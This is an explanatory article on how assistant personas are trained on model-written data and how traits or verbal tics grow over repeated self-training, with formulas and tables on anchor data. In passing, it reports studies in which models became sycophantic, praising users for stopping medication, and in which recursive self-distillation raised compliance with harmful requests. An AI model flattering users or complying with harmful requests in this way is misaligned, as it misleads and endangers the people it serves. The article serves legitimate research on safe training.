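# Using human-written data and varied generation to keep a model's persona traits from growing when it trains on its own text

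## How a model comes to write its own character training data

Character training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers give it a chosen set of traits and a manner of speaking. It comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, so to get one voice reliably, developers train it further on thousands of examples of that voice. People could write these examples, but in the best-documented pipelines a model writes them, sometimes the same model that will train on them.

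This method is inexpensive and it works, but a model's writing contains the model's own habits as well as the character the developer asked for, and the next model to train on the text learns both. A developer may repeat the cycle, and each round consists of a model generating text and a model then training on it. Over several rounds, a disposition or verbal habit may rise above its level in the seed model, the first model in the series to receive the trait. This rise is called amplification. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that traits held steady or faded in most such loops. To deal with the exceptions, a developer has to know how training on text changes a model's behaviour.

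### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that each pair a prompt with an answer. Training adjusts the model to make the answer more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For example, the prompt might be "My bread didn't rise, what went wrong?" and the answer "Most likely your yeast was dead. Stir a little into warm water with sugar, and if it hasn't foamed in ten minutes, buy a new packet."

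Manning's textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-tuning* describes this training as the step that teaches a model to respond to instructions instead of just continuing text. Manning adds that the model learns mainly from the answers. The procedure doesn't separate what an answer says from how it is worded, so ten thousand answers that open with "Most likely" will teach a model to do the same.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, needs two answers to each prompt: a chosen answer to move towards and a rejected answer to move away from. For the bread question the chosen answer might run "Ah, the brick. Every baker has made one. Your yeast was probably dead," and the rejected answer "Bread may fail to rise for several reasons, including inactive yeast." Training minimises this quantity:

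−log σ( β · [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Training makes the model more likely than the frozen copy to write the chosen answer and less likely to write the rejected one.

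In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert credits DPO with opening this kind of work to many more groups. Lambert notes that it needs only pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. But the formula has no term for what the developer intended. The two bread answers differ in humour, length and the word "Ah", so training shifts the model on all three.

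### Open Character Training

The large AI companies do not publish their full methods for training character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) towards 11 personas, including humorous, poetic, sycophantic, loving and deliberately malicious assistants.

A person first writes a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One line for the humorous persona reads "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers revised the wording after seeing how early models turned out.

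The next step is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a large set of prompts in character. Some prompts come from LIMA, an existing public dataset. The rest relate to the constitution. The researchers wrote several by hand for each of its statements and had a larger Llama model generate similar ones. The teacher's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) contains the constitution word for word and tells the teacher not to disclose its traits. The researchers also write the first sentence of the teacher's private reasoning, which is about matching the response to its character.

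The student answers the same prompts with no such instructions. Each DPO pair uses the teacher's answer as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one. The researchers remove the constitution and the reasoning before training, which leaves about 6 million tokens for each combination of model and persona.

Even at this stage, a striking expression in the constitution can leak into thousands of the teacher's answers, because the constitution precedes each one. The teacher also has habits that the student lacks, and DPO reinforces any such habit as if it made the answer better. Maiya and colleagues added a term to the loss, with a weight of 0.1, that directly raises the probability of the chosen answers. This term acts as a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to copy whatever the answers contain.

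After distillation, the student generates its own training data. The researchers sample 1,000 responses to each of ten reflective prompts, which include requests for a letter to an old version of itself, a Wikipedia-style biography and a diary entry. The system prompt again contains the constitution, with an extra line to encourage reflection. Two copies of the student then hold 2,000 conversations of ten turns each. Half of these begin with an offer of complete freedom and half with an invitation to reflect. Many shorter conversations lacked the creativity the researchers wanted, and longer ones risked becoming too esoteric to understand. The researchers then use supervised fine-tuning to train the student for one pass on all 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens.

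A thousand responses to one prompt, all from one model, are likely to share openings and turns of phrase. If 30% of the reflections used the same pet metaphor, it would appear in 3,000 of the 12,000 transcripts. In one biography that Maiya and colleagues print, the nonchalant Llama lists "eight guiding principles" that restate its constitution. They consider such restatement useful because it teaches the persona, but the trained model would copy a catchphrase in the same way. In the conversations, each turn becomes context for the next, so repeating a phrase can also make it more likely to recur within a single transcript, although the researchers found the prose far more varied in the conversations than in the reflections.

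Training on self-written text can also weaken a model's habits. When the researchers asked the original Llama for a haiku, it kept writing about winter and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after distillation, and it produced a haiku about popcorn only after the introspective stage. This is one anecdote, but it is a reason not to assume that self-training always narrows a model's range.

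The published pipeline runs once, and a loop begins only if a developer uses the finished model to write the next model's data. The single pass worked as its designers wanted, and the character withstood instructions to drop the act better than one created by a system prompt alone. Lambert (2025), a co-author, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* that a character is easy to imprint. Getting data that matched the intention was harder, because data meant to enforce a personality easily goes wrong unexpectedly.

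Parts of the recipe may become outdated. *A list of research directions in character training*, an undated post, notes that other methods have generally overtaken DPO elsewhere in training. It also treats the relative value of reflections and self-conversations as an open question.

### When the model also ranks the answers

Anthropic had described a related method more than a year earlier. According to *Claude's Character* (2024), Claude 3 was the company's first model to go through character training. Researchers drew up a list of traits, and Claude generated user messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values. With the traits in view, Claude then wrote several responses to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the character. The researchers used the resulting data to train a preference model, which scores answers. People wrote the traits and closely checked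 how each one changed the model's behaviour, but all the training data came from Claude. In an interview reproduced in Lambert's *Lecture 13*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic said "it's like Claude's training in its own character".

In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that its approach had changed a good deal since that account. It said Claude now uses a long prose constitution to construct many kinds of training data, including conversations, responses and rankings. Anthropic can use this data to train future versions, so the loop can run from one version of Claude to the next.

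Ranking a model's answers before training on them can make a trait more common in a way that plain copying doesn't. Suppose a model uses some phrase in 10% of its answers. If the next model simply imitates those answers, it should use the phrase about 10% of the time. But if a judge selects the training answers, and the phrase doubles an answer's odds of selection, the phrase will appear in about 18% of the selected answers before any training has happened.

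### A growing trait, a growing tic and model collapse

People who worry about models training on their own output often confuse three problems. The first is the growth of a trait, a disposition that shows across many answers, such as warmth, sarcasm or flattery. The second is the growth of a tic, a surface habit of wording or format, such as a favourite opening or metaphor. Lambert draws a similar line between "features", the sequences of words a model repeats, and "behaviors", the way those sequences link together. The third is model collapse, a loss of quality or variety in a model that trains repeatedly on model-written text.

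Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. Some concern rising error on real data, while others concern shrinking variety or the disappearance of rare cases. One image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off in the same graph as evidence that the model had avoided it.

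To distinguish the problems, we can use a hypothetical example in which three developers each run the same warm-mannered cooking assistant through five rounds of self-training.

| | Warmth, 0–100 | Answers containing "kitchen magic" | Different dishes in 100 requests for supper ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 60 | 5% | 40 |
| Only the trait grows | 85 | 5% | 40 |
| Only the tic grows | 60 | 45% | 40 |
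| Only collapse occurs | 60 | 5% | 6 |

When only the trait grows, in this case warmth, the assistant consoles people who just wanted an oven temperature, but it words the consolation differently each time. When only the verbal tic grows, the assistant is no warmer than before, but nearly half its answers promise kitchen magic. When the assistant's answers collapse, it is still polite but suggests lentil soup to almost everyone.

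In real cases, the growth of a habit or trait is harder to separate from a general decline in the model's output, but it sometimes happens without one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal tic, mentioning goblins, that spread through models that otherwise worked normally. Roe and colleagues studied a trait. They gave models a superstitious optimism and then trained them by DPO, over repeated rounds, to prefer their own recent outputs. In most runs where the optimism grew, the answers stayed coherent and at first became more varied. Coherence and variety fell together only in the more extreme runs.

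Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, report a similar order of events for social bias, which is not a persona trait. They trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on biographies it had generated by continuing human-written openings. After one round, a score for the gap between how well the model recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 42.1 to 42.0.

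The separation had ended by the fifth round, when the gap was 19.4 and the test result had dropped to 32.1, which suggests the model was no longer healthy. Proskurina and colleagues also point to steadily improving perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But they computed it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the data had become more predictable. Their results suggest that bias can grow before a model obviously declines, but don't show that it can grow without such a decline.

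Developers therefore need to measure each problem separately. Counting repeated phrases will not reveal an assistant that flatters in different words each time, and a test of general knowledge may reveal neither the flattery nor the repetition.

### What the controls have to do

A useful control limits unwanted growth in a trait while keeping the intended character at roughly its strength in the seed model, across topics and formats. Enough neutral text in the training data will keep an assistant's sarcasm from growing too strong, but may leave it with no sarcasm at all, even if sarcasm was intended. The two aims conflict because traits and tics appear in the same sentences. For example, a poetic assistant needs metaphors, but repeating the same metaphor in every answer is a tic.

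Developers have five ways to work on the data itself:

- They can keep anchor data, which is text from outside the loop and usually written by people, in every round.
- They can accumulate data, training each round on everything from earlier rounds together with the newest text, instead of replacing the old with the new.
- They can vary how the text comes about, by changing the prompts, the personas and the models that write it.
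- They can look for phrases that recur too often and limit how many training examples contain them.
- They can filter out or rewrite text with an unwanted style before the next model trains on it.

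## Finding out whether the training loop amplifies at all

Before applying any of these controls, a developer should run the loop without them and measure whether the trait grows. Often it doesn't, so a control can easily seem to have prevented growth that would never have happened. Roe and colleagues found amplification in only 12 of 270 runs of one kind of loop. At that rate, if a developer mixed human-written text into ten such loops and the text had no effect, there would still be about a 63% chance that none of the ten showed amplification.

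### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues gave each of their models one of seven traits: bliss (a mystical, gushing tone), superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment, and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. In one seed example, a user has decided to replace all their books with rocks, and the assistant calls it a genius move. The researchers chose such extreme examples because more realistic set-ups had produced no amplification.

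Training on the seed examples produced the seed model, and the researchers then ran the loop in three forms:

- supervised fine-tuning on chat answers to everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas
- supervised fine-tuning on documents, which the model continued from a neutral opening such as a headline about a science competition (a tiny imitation of pretraining on a web full of model-written text)
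- DPO on pairs of chat answers.

For both kinds of fine-tuning, each round normally started again from the original model, which is called reinitialization. Only text passed from one round to the next, and each round used only the newest text.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait, rating each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth round or later. This threshold filters out noise in the judge's scores, but it also excludes a steady rise of 10 points, and a seed model that scores 90 can't meet it because the scale ends at 100.

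### Plain copying rarely makes a trait grow

All 12 cases of amplification in the 270 runs came from training on documents. Five involved bliss, five involved NVIDIA, and two involved misalignment. Small changes could remove the effect. With Qwen3-32B, the largest model in these runs, misalignment and bliss grew in some runs with 30 documents per round, but held steady or faded with 50.

Fine-tuning on chat answers was just as sensitive to small changes in setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger batches made the outcome steadier. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed at about the same level, and in some longer runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing.

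The researchers then repeated runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. When they started from the same seed model, superstitious optimism grew again in none of ten repeats and sycophancy in five of ten. Across all the settings they repeated, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs when they reused the seed model and in 1 of 170 when they also retrained that model. Hopelessness accounted for 36 of the 43.

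Growth was fragile, but less so than the figure of 1 in 170 suggests. Hopelessness rose abruptly with the number of seed examples, and going from 14 to 16 raised the seed model's score from just past 5 to past 40. A retrained seed model often had almost no hopelessness to amplify. It is therefore safer for a developer to test the loop with the exact seed model they plan to use, since another model from the same recipe may behave differently.

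### Why continued DPO is different

DPO reliably made traits grow when each round started from the previous round's weights. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original, so every round pushed the model further towards its recent behaviour and away from its original behaviour. Roe and colleagues meant this setup to resemble a company that keeps updating one model while its users keep preferring the newest version.

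The frozen copy in the DPO formula doesn't stop a trait from growing over several rounds of continued DPO, because the copy is the previous round's model. It limits the change in each round but not the total change. If one round can raise a trait by about eight points, six continued rounds could raise it by about 48, while a restarted round always begins at the original level.

On Qwen3-4B, superstitious optimism grew in every run with at least 80 answer pairs per round. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly changed. Refreshing the rejected answers didn't stop optimism from growing, even when they came from a model just one round older than the one that wrote the chosen answers, because the older model showed slightly less optimism.

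In these experiments, traits grew reliably only when training used a preference for the model's latest answers and the weights carried over between rounds. The researchers trained one model continuously on its own documents, without preferences, and found no significant amplification. In repeat runs of fine-tuning on chat answers, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 runs when the weights carried over and in 20 of 30 when each round restarted.

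A newer exception comes from safety research and doesn't concern persona. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a model to answer as it would if its prompt contained an extra, harmless cue. This raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 31% to 97% without a preference judge. Character training has a similar step when a model writes with its constitution in view and then trains on the text without it. It is unknown whether repeating that step would strengthen a persona, but a developer who carries weights over shouldn't assume that the loop is safe because it has no judge.

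### What growth does to the writing

When a trait grew under fine-tuning, the quality of the writing usually fell too. One superstitiously optimistic model answered mostly in lucky emojis. Models trained towards hopelessness got stuck repeating apologies or single tokens. Roe and colleagues see this decline as partial protection, because a developer would notice that something had gone wrong.

Sycophancy had fewer warning signs because the sycophantic models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards, often with the template "You're not just X, you're Y". A coherence score alone could fail to detect this.

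Continued DPO also avoided some of the damage, but by the fourth round sentences had become much shorter even in coherent answers, so sentence length is worth tracking alongside coherence in any loop that uses DPO. Roe and colleagues attribute the difference between DPO and fine-tuning with restarts to how each method passes on a trait. Fine-tuning with restarts trains a fresh model to imitate its predecessor, and each copy loses some of the original, while DPO keeps moving the same model in one direction. DPO's peak learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was also 15 times lower than the rate for fine-tuning, which may have helped.

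### Restarting from the original model

Reinitialization removed most of the growth under DPO. The exception was training with a large dataset in each round and a constant learning rate, where the score still rose but stopped rising after the second round.

This is good evidence that restarting limits growth, but weaker evidence that it preserves a character. The first round of DPO had barely raised the traits above the original model's level, so the restarted models mostly stayed at a level where the traits hardly showed. The DPO runs therefore don't show whether a seed model that is already as warm as its developer intended would stay that warm. The fine-tuning runs suggest that it might with hundreds of examples per round, but that the warmth could easily disappear with a few dozen.

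The researchers also concede that companies may find restarting unrealistic, because improvements would no longer build up from one model to the next. Work on other skills suggests that the loss may be smaller than it sounds, since the training data can also carry improvements forward. In *Interactive Evolution* (2024), Llama 2 7B averaged 58.69 on agent, maths and logic tasks when every round restarted from the original model with updated data, compared with 53.32 when training continued from earlier weights. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports a smaller advantage for restarting. A model that started from an already fine-tuned version reached 96% of the performance of one that started from the base model.

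The advantage isn't universal, as *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) found that continuing from the last round's weights worked best for a model learning to reason about images and text together. None of the three papers tested a persona, so a developer would have to measure the effect on both skill and character.

For developers who can't restart, Roe and colleagues suggest alternating DPO with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset. They reason that supervised fine-tuning alone seldom amplified a trait, and that DPO's built-in limit works on individual tokens, so it may miss a slow drift in broader behaviour. If the dataset showed the character at its intended strength, training on it might correct a trait that had grown or faded. They left this idea for future work.

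### The argument that habits must grow

Older research on iterated learning predicts more growth than Roe and colleagues found. Iterated learning is the study of chains in which each learner copies the one before, and such chains drift towards the learners' existing biases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the method to Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 had people reproduce a story or image from memory and pass their version to the next person.

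Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), applied this argument to language models. They treat a model as a learner that chooses between hypotheses, where a hypothesis is a general way of answering, such as writing briefly or at length. The learner begins with a prior, P₀(h), which is how probable it considers each hypothesis h before it has any data. After receiving m examples from its predecessor, it picks the hypothesis with the highest value of

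average log p(example | h) + (1/m) · log P₀(h)

and uses that hypothesis to write examples for the next learner. The first term favours hypotheses that fit the examples, and the second pulls the learner back towards its prior. If every learner has the same prior, the pull always has the same direction, and Ren and colleagues prove that the chain eventually settles on a hypothesis where the prior has a peak. Filtering the examples between rounds can rule out some hypotheses and so steer the chain elsewhere.

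They also tested the prediction with DPO on Llama 2 7B. In each round the model wrote several answers to a prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and the best and worst became a training pair. The answers grew steadily longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth while keeping the answers helpful, but pushing too hard for brevity made them worse. Length is a surface habit, so this result is evidence about stylistic tics.

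Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the theory without a preference judge. They ran Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B through ten rounds, generating 50,000 passages per round and restarting from the same base model each time. They measured grammar, not persona. Llama's proportion of regular verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, as the model began to write "wringed" for "wrung".

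Another measure tracked how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms. It rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31. Guo and colleagues point out that a rise followed by a fall isn't what we'd expect from the kind of steady amplification Ren and colleagues describe.

| Loop | Weights carried over? | Preference or judge? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, documents | No | No | Planted traits grew in 12 of 270 runs |
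| Roe and colleagues, restarted DPO | No | Yes | Planted traits mostly flat |
| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | Yes | Yes | Planted traits grew reliably |
| Ren and colleagues, DPO | Yes | Yes | Answers grew longer |
| Guo and colleagues, documents | No | No | Regular verbs became more common |

Most of these results are compatible if the original model's leanings determine what grows. Restarting from the original model each round restores those leanings. A habit the model already leans towards, such as regular verbs, can then keep growing through the data, while a planted trait that the model lacked should fade. If the weights carry over instead, the planted trait becomes part of the next round's starting point. On this reading, restarting protects less against a model's existing habits than against a character that a developer has added.

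The 1/m term may also explain why large batches kept bliss steady. A prior that favours plain answers over blissful ones by three to one contributes a factor of about 1.12 per example in a batch of 10, but only 1.001 in a batch of 1,000. In the larger batch, the examples outweigh the prior, and each model stays close to its predecessor.

Hopelessness doesn't fit this account well. The original models scored only 2 to 4.5 on it, yet it grew more often than any other trait in the repeat runs. Many of the models in those runs ended up repeating apologies, so they may have been drifting towards repetition, and the judge may have scored the apologies as despair.

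Political bias can also grow under plain copying. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became more politically skewed with every round, mostly to the right, even when the researchers controlled model collapse. This may be another leaning that was present from the start, but it shows why a low rate for seven planted traits can't replace a test of the habit a developer cares about.

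### How far the numbers apply

The rate of 12 in 270 does not predict the rate for a commercial model. Roe and colleagues used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but their DPO results come from a 4-billion-parameter model. Their training sets ranged from a few dozen examples to around a thousand, whereas the Open Character Training pipeline generates 12,000 transcripts for a single persona. Twelve single-turn questions per trait also can't show whether a character changes over a long conversation.

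Some choices in the experiments made growth more likely than it would be in practice. The seed examples were extreme, and the open-ended questions made it easy for the traits to appear. The later rounds also contained no human-written text, so the experiments can't show whether adding some would have stopped the growth that did occur.

### Testing a particular loop

A pilot should use the developer's own seed model, run for at least five rounds, and repeat the whole loop several times with different random seeds. In every round, the developer should score the answers for the trait and for coherence, count recurring phrases, and have someone read a sample. If the trait grows in these runs, the developer has a baseline for judging a control.

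Reusing one random seed can ruin such a test, because it can create repetition that a developer might attribute to the model. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) generated text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and gave every request in every round the same seed. The identical random draws favoured the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training made those words more probable, and the same draws favoured them again in the next round. In three rounds the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15%, even though each round restarted from the base model. With a separate seed for each request, the share stayed above 99%.

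If there is no time for a full pilot, three questions give a rough idea of the risk:

1. Does each round start from the last round's weights? If it restarts from the original model, a planted trait is more likely to hold or fade than to grow, and the developer should mainly watch for habits the original already had. If the weights carry over, small changes can add up, particularly when the model writes its training data with instructions that training then removes.
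2. Does a judge, a reward or a user's preference select the text? Selection can raise a habit's frequency in every round, and a reward lay behind OpenAI's goblins. Where the weights also carry over, the developer should expect growth, compare every round with the seed model and consider restarting.
3. Does each round discard the earlier data? If so, the seed examples disappear after the first round, and later models learn the character only from copies of copies. The trait could drift either way, so the developer should set a lower limit for its score as well as an upper one.

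## Choosing how much human-written data to keep

If a trait or tic grows in a pilot, the developer can add anchor data, such as human-written text, to every round. This brings its average rate back towards the rate at which people show it. The developer needs enough anchor data to stop the growth rather than just slow it, but not so much that the assistant loses its character as well as its tics.

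The evidence on how much human-written data to add comes from mathematics and from experiments on images, repetition, political bias and gender bias. None of the experiments concerned a persona, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

### Two limits on drift

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a dataset that grows in every round. People add m new examples, the latest model adds k, and developers retrain the model on everything so far. Suppose that the bias in a model's output never differs from the bias in its training data by more than d. Taori and Hashimoto proved that, however many rounds follow, the model's bias stays within

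d · (m + k) / m

of the bias in the original human data. If d is 2 percentage points and people supply half of the new examples, the total drift can't exceed 4 points. With one human example to every nine from the model, the limit rises to 20 points.

Suppose people supply a share f of the new data, and the model has settled b points above the human level. The human examples have no excess bias, so the mixture is (1 − f)b points above the human level. Training then adds at most d, so b is at most (1 − f)b + d. Rearranging gives the formula's maximum for b, d / f.

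A small d therefore matters as much as a large human share. In one test, a model learned to label photographs of activities such as cooking. In the categories where people had labelled about 70% of the subjects as female, the first model labelled 90% as female, so d was 20 points. The formula then allows a drift of 40 points even when people supply half the new labels, which would take the figure past 100%. After 16 rounds with that half share, the model labelled 95% of the subjects as female. When people supplied only a fifth of the new labels, it labelled 97% as female. The larger human share made little difference because the first training run had already caused most of the bias.

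Another test measured something closer to a verbal tic. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences, with the model supplying 80% of the new text, and counted quotation marks, which piled up in repetitive passages. When the model drew each word at random from the more probable ones, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per text over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula's upper bound. Such a search over-represents whatever is already common, so the model's output no longer matches the proportions in its training data. A developer who generates text this way can't rely on the bound.

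Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, added human selection to the training loop. The model writes K samples, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks mixed with reference data. The drift stays bounded as long as there are fewer than 1/(K − 1) picks for each reference example. To meet that condition, a developer who keeps the better of two answers would need reference data to make up more than half of each round, and one who keeps the best of four would need more than three-quarters.

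The bound is −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), in units of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By the same reasoning, no kind of output can become more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as common as it is in the reference data, which is an easier limit to use. With two samples to choose from (K = 2) and four reference examples for each pick (λ = 1/4), that factor is 1.33, so a phrase in 1% of the reference text could appear in at most about 1.3% of the model's output.

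Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average reward still ends up above its starting level, so reference data limits the effect of selection without cancelling it. Their results on simple artificial data and small images were consistent with this. When they kept the images that a classifier was most confident about, some classes displaced others. With two real images for every generated one, the classes stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and then levelled off.

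Two later papers extend this result. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allowed for judges who disagree with one another. They restated the condition as a reference share above 1 − 1/K, and proved that the loop then settles into a single end state, which depends on the reference data, its share and the judges, but not on the starting model. This is a problem for preserving a persona, because after enough rounds the seed model's warmth or sarcasm no longer affects the result.

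Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on each other's output, as might happen if an assistant learns from a model that has learned from it. The models still converge if both keep enough real data, and their difference from models trained only on real data then grows at most in proportion to the share of synthetic data. However, the proof assumes a mathematically convenient kind of loss function that neural networks generally lack. The paper also found that selecting more text by human preference can make a model fit those preferences less well, because the other model's output distorts the effect of the selection.

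These proofs describe models that imitate a mixture of selected and reference text. Zhao and colleagues say their two-sample case is similar to DPO but not an instance of it. The theory therefore gives less assurance about continued DPO, the loop in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow most reliably, so a developer who uses it has more need to test.

### An illustration with one tic

The limits above cover the worst case. A developer can use a short formula to follow one tic from round to round and see what a typical loop might do. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

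Let q be the share of the model's answers that contain the tic, and h its share in the human text. A judge selects among the model's answers and multiplies the odds of the tic by w, the selection factor. After selection, the tic appears in wq/(1 − q + wq) of the model's answers. If human text makes up a share a of the next round's training data, and the next model reproduces the mixture exactly, the new rate is

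q′ = a · h + (1 − a) · wq / (1 − q + wq)

This is Zhao and colleagues' update rule for a very large pool of samples, simplified to the case where each text either has the tic or doesn't.

Suppose the tic starts in 1% of the model's answers, people also use it 1% of the time, and w is 1.5. With a human share of 20%, selection raises the tic from 1% to 1.49% in the first round, and mixing in the human text lowers it to 1.39%. The next round starts from 1.39%, so this small increase compounds.

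| Human share of each round | Tic after ten rounds | Tic in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 100% |
| 10% | 19% | 70% |
| 20% | 10% | 41% |
| 40% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

With 20% human text, the tic is still growing toward 41% after ten rounds. A developer who stopped there might think the problem was nearly solved, because the human text had cut the tic from 37% to 10%. With 40% human text, the tic levels off at a rate that few users would notice.

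The change between those two rows comes from a threshold. While the tic is rare, 1 − q + wq is close to 1, so selection multiplies the rate by about w and the formula becomes

q′ ≈ a · h + (1 − a) · w · q

If (1 − a)w is greater than 1, the model's part of the mixture contains more of the tic in each round than in the last. If it is less than 1, the growth dies away. The break-even point is

a = 1 − 1/w

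The threshold is one third human-written text for a selection factor of 1.5, about 9% for a factor of 1.1, half for a factor of 2 and two-thirds for a factor of 3. It is approximate, and a developer shouldn't aim for it exactly, because with one third human-written text the tic in this example would still climb to about 8%.

The result has the same form as the condition 1 − 1/K because picking one answer out of K can make a rare tic at most K times as common, so K is the largest value w could take. A developer who keeps the best of four answers and knows nothing about the judge would need more than 75% reference data to be safe. If the judge favours the tic by a factor of only 1.5, 40% would be enough.

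The developer can measure w in one round by counting how often the tic appears in all the generated answers and in the selected ones. If it appears in 2% of the first group and 3% of the second, the odds have risen by a factor of about 1.5. This count misses any growth that comes from training itself, so the developer should also compare the next model's rate with the rate in its training data, and allow a margin if the model's rate is higher. When w is 3 or more, correcting the judge will probably be easier than finding enough human text to outweigh it.

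### What ordinary human text does to a wanted trait

The same formula shows that anchor data can weaken a trait the developer wants to keep. Suppose that 60% of an assistant's answers are noticeably warm, as the developer intended, and that no judge favours warmth, so w is 1. The developer then makes human text 20% of the training data, and only 1% of that text is warm in this way. Over five rounds, the rate of warm answers falls from 60% to 48%, 39%, 31%, 25% and 20%. With a 5% share of human text, it falls to 47% after five rounds.

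Warmth may still decline even if the judge favors it. With w at 1.5 and a human share of 40%, the rate of warmth falls from 60% to 17% in five rounds and eventually reaches 3.5%, the same level as the tic. The formula applies equally to valued traits and annoying phrases, so ordinary human text greatly reduces either one if it is rare in that text.

The formula treats all the text as one pool, but a real model that trains on warm chat answers and neutral encyclopedia articles might learn to be warm in chat and neutral in articles. The trait would then survive better than the formula suggests. The anchor would also do less to limit the tic, because it would have little effect on the chat answers where the tic appears. Anchor data meant to limit a tic in conversation should therefore be mostly conversation.

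### Writing the anchor text in character

One remedy is to have people write anchor text in the assistant's character. Writers could receive the same constitution as the model and answer the same kinds of prompts, each in their own words. The anchor data would then show the trait at about the intended strength without repeating the model's stock phrases.

Suppose the human writers produce warm answers 60% of the time, 40% of the training data is human-written, and the judge favours warmth by a factor of 1.5. The model's share of warm answers then settles near 71%. With no human-written data, it would rise to 100%.

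A cheaper option is to save a batch of the seed model's own answers and include it in every round. Ferbach and colleagues note that their bound holds when the reference data comes from the initial model, and the loop then stays close to that model. However, the saved answers also contain the seed model's verbal tics. The next table applies the formula to the warm cooking assistant from earlier, which said "kitchen magic" in 5% of its answers. It assumes that people write the phrase 1% of the time and that the judge favours both warmth and the phrase by a factor of 1.5.

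| Anchor data, 40% of each round | Warm answers in the long run | "Kitchen magic" in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary human text | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Saved answers from the seed model | 71% | 13% |
| Human text written in character | 71% | 3.5% |

The last row is the only one where the assistant keeps its warmth and use of the phrase stays low. But warmth still ends 11 points above its intended level because the judge favours it. The developer could compensate by requesting anchor text that is slightly less warm than the target. In this example, if the writers were warm in 46% of their answers, the assistant would stay warm in 60% of its own.

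This is arithmetic, and the experiments that support it used images, not text. People who write in character can also introduce their own tics. If one writer supplies most of the anchor text and ends every recipe with "happy cooking", the model will learn the phrase too. Using several writers and counting their recurring phrases would reduce the risk.

### Keeping 10% of real political articles

The most direct test of keeping human-written data in a language model's training loop measured political bias. Holistic AI fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles from American media, a third each from left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. The model then produced a synthetic version of every article by reading each block of 64 tokens and generating the next 64, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers trained the model further on these synthetic articles, had it generate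 a new set, and repeated the cycle for ten generations. They used a separate classifier to measure the political lean of the output.

Without any control, the share of right-leaning articles peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round, the share was 41.9% in the tenth generation. With accumulation, it was 42.7%. A balanced model would have produced about 33%, so neither control removed the lean entirely.

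This comparison makes the controls look slightly better than they are, because it uses the highest point of one run and the end of the others. The final untreated articles are also a poor baseline, because the model's text had broken down by the tenth generation. One article about immigration policy consisted largely of the words "the president" repeated, so a classifier's rating of its political leaning means little.

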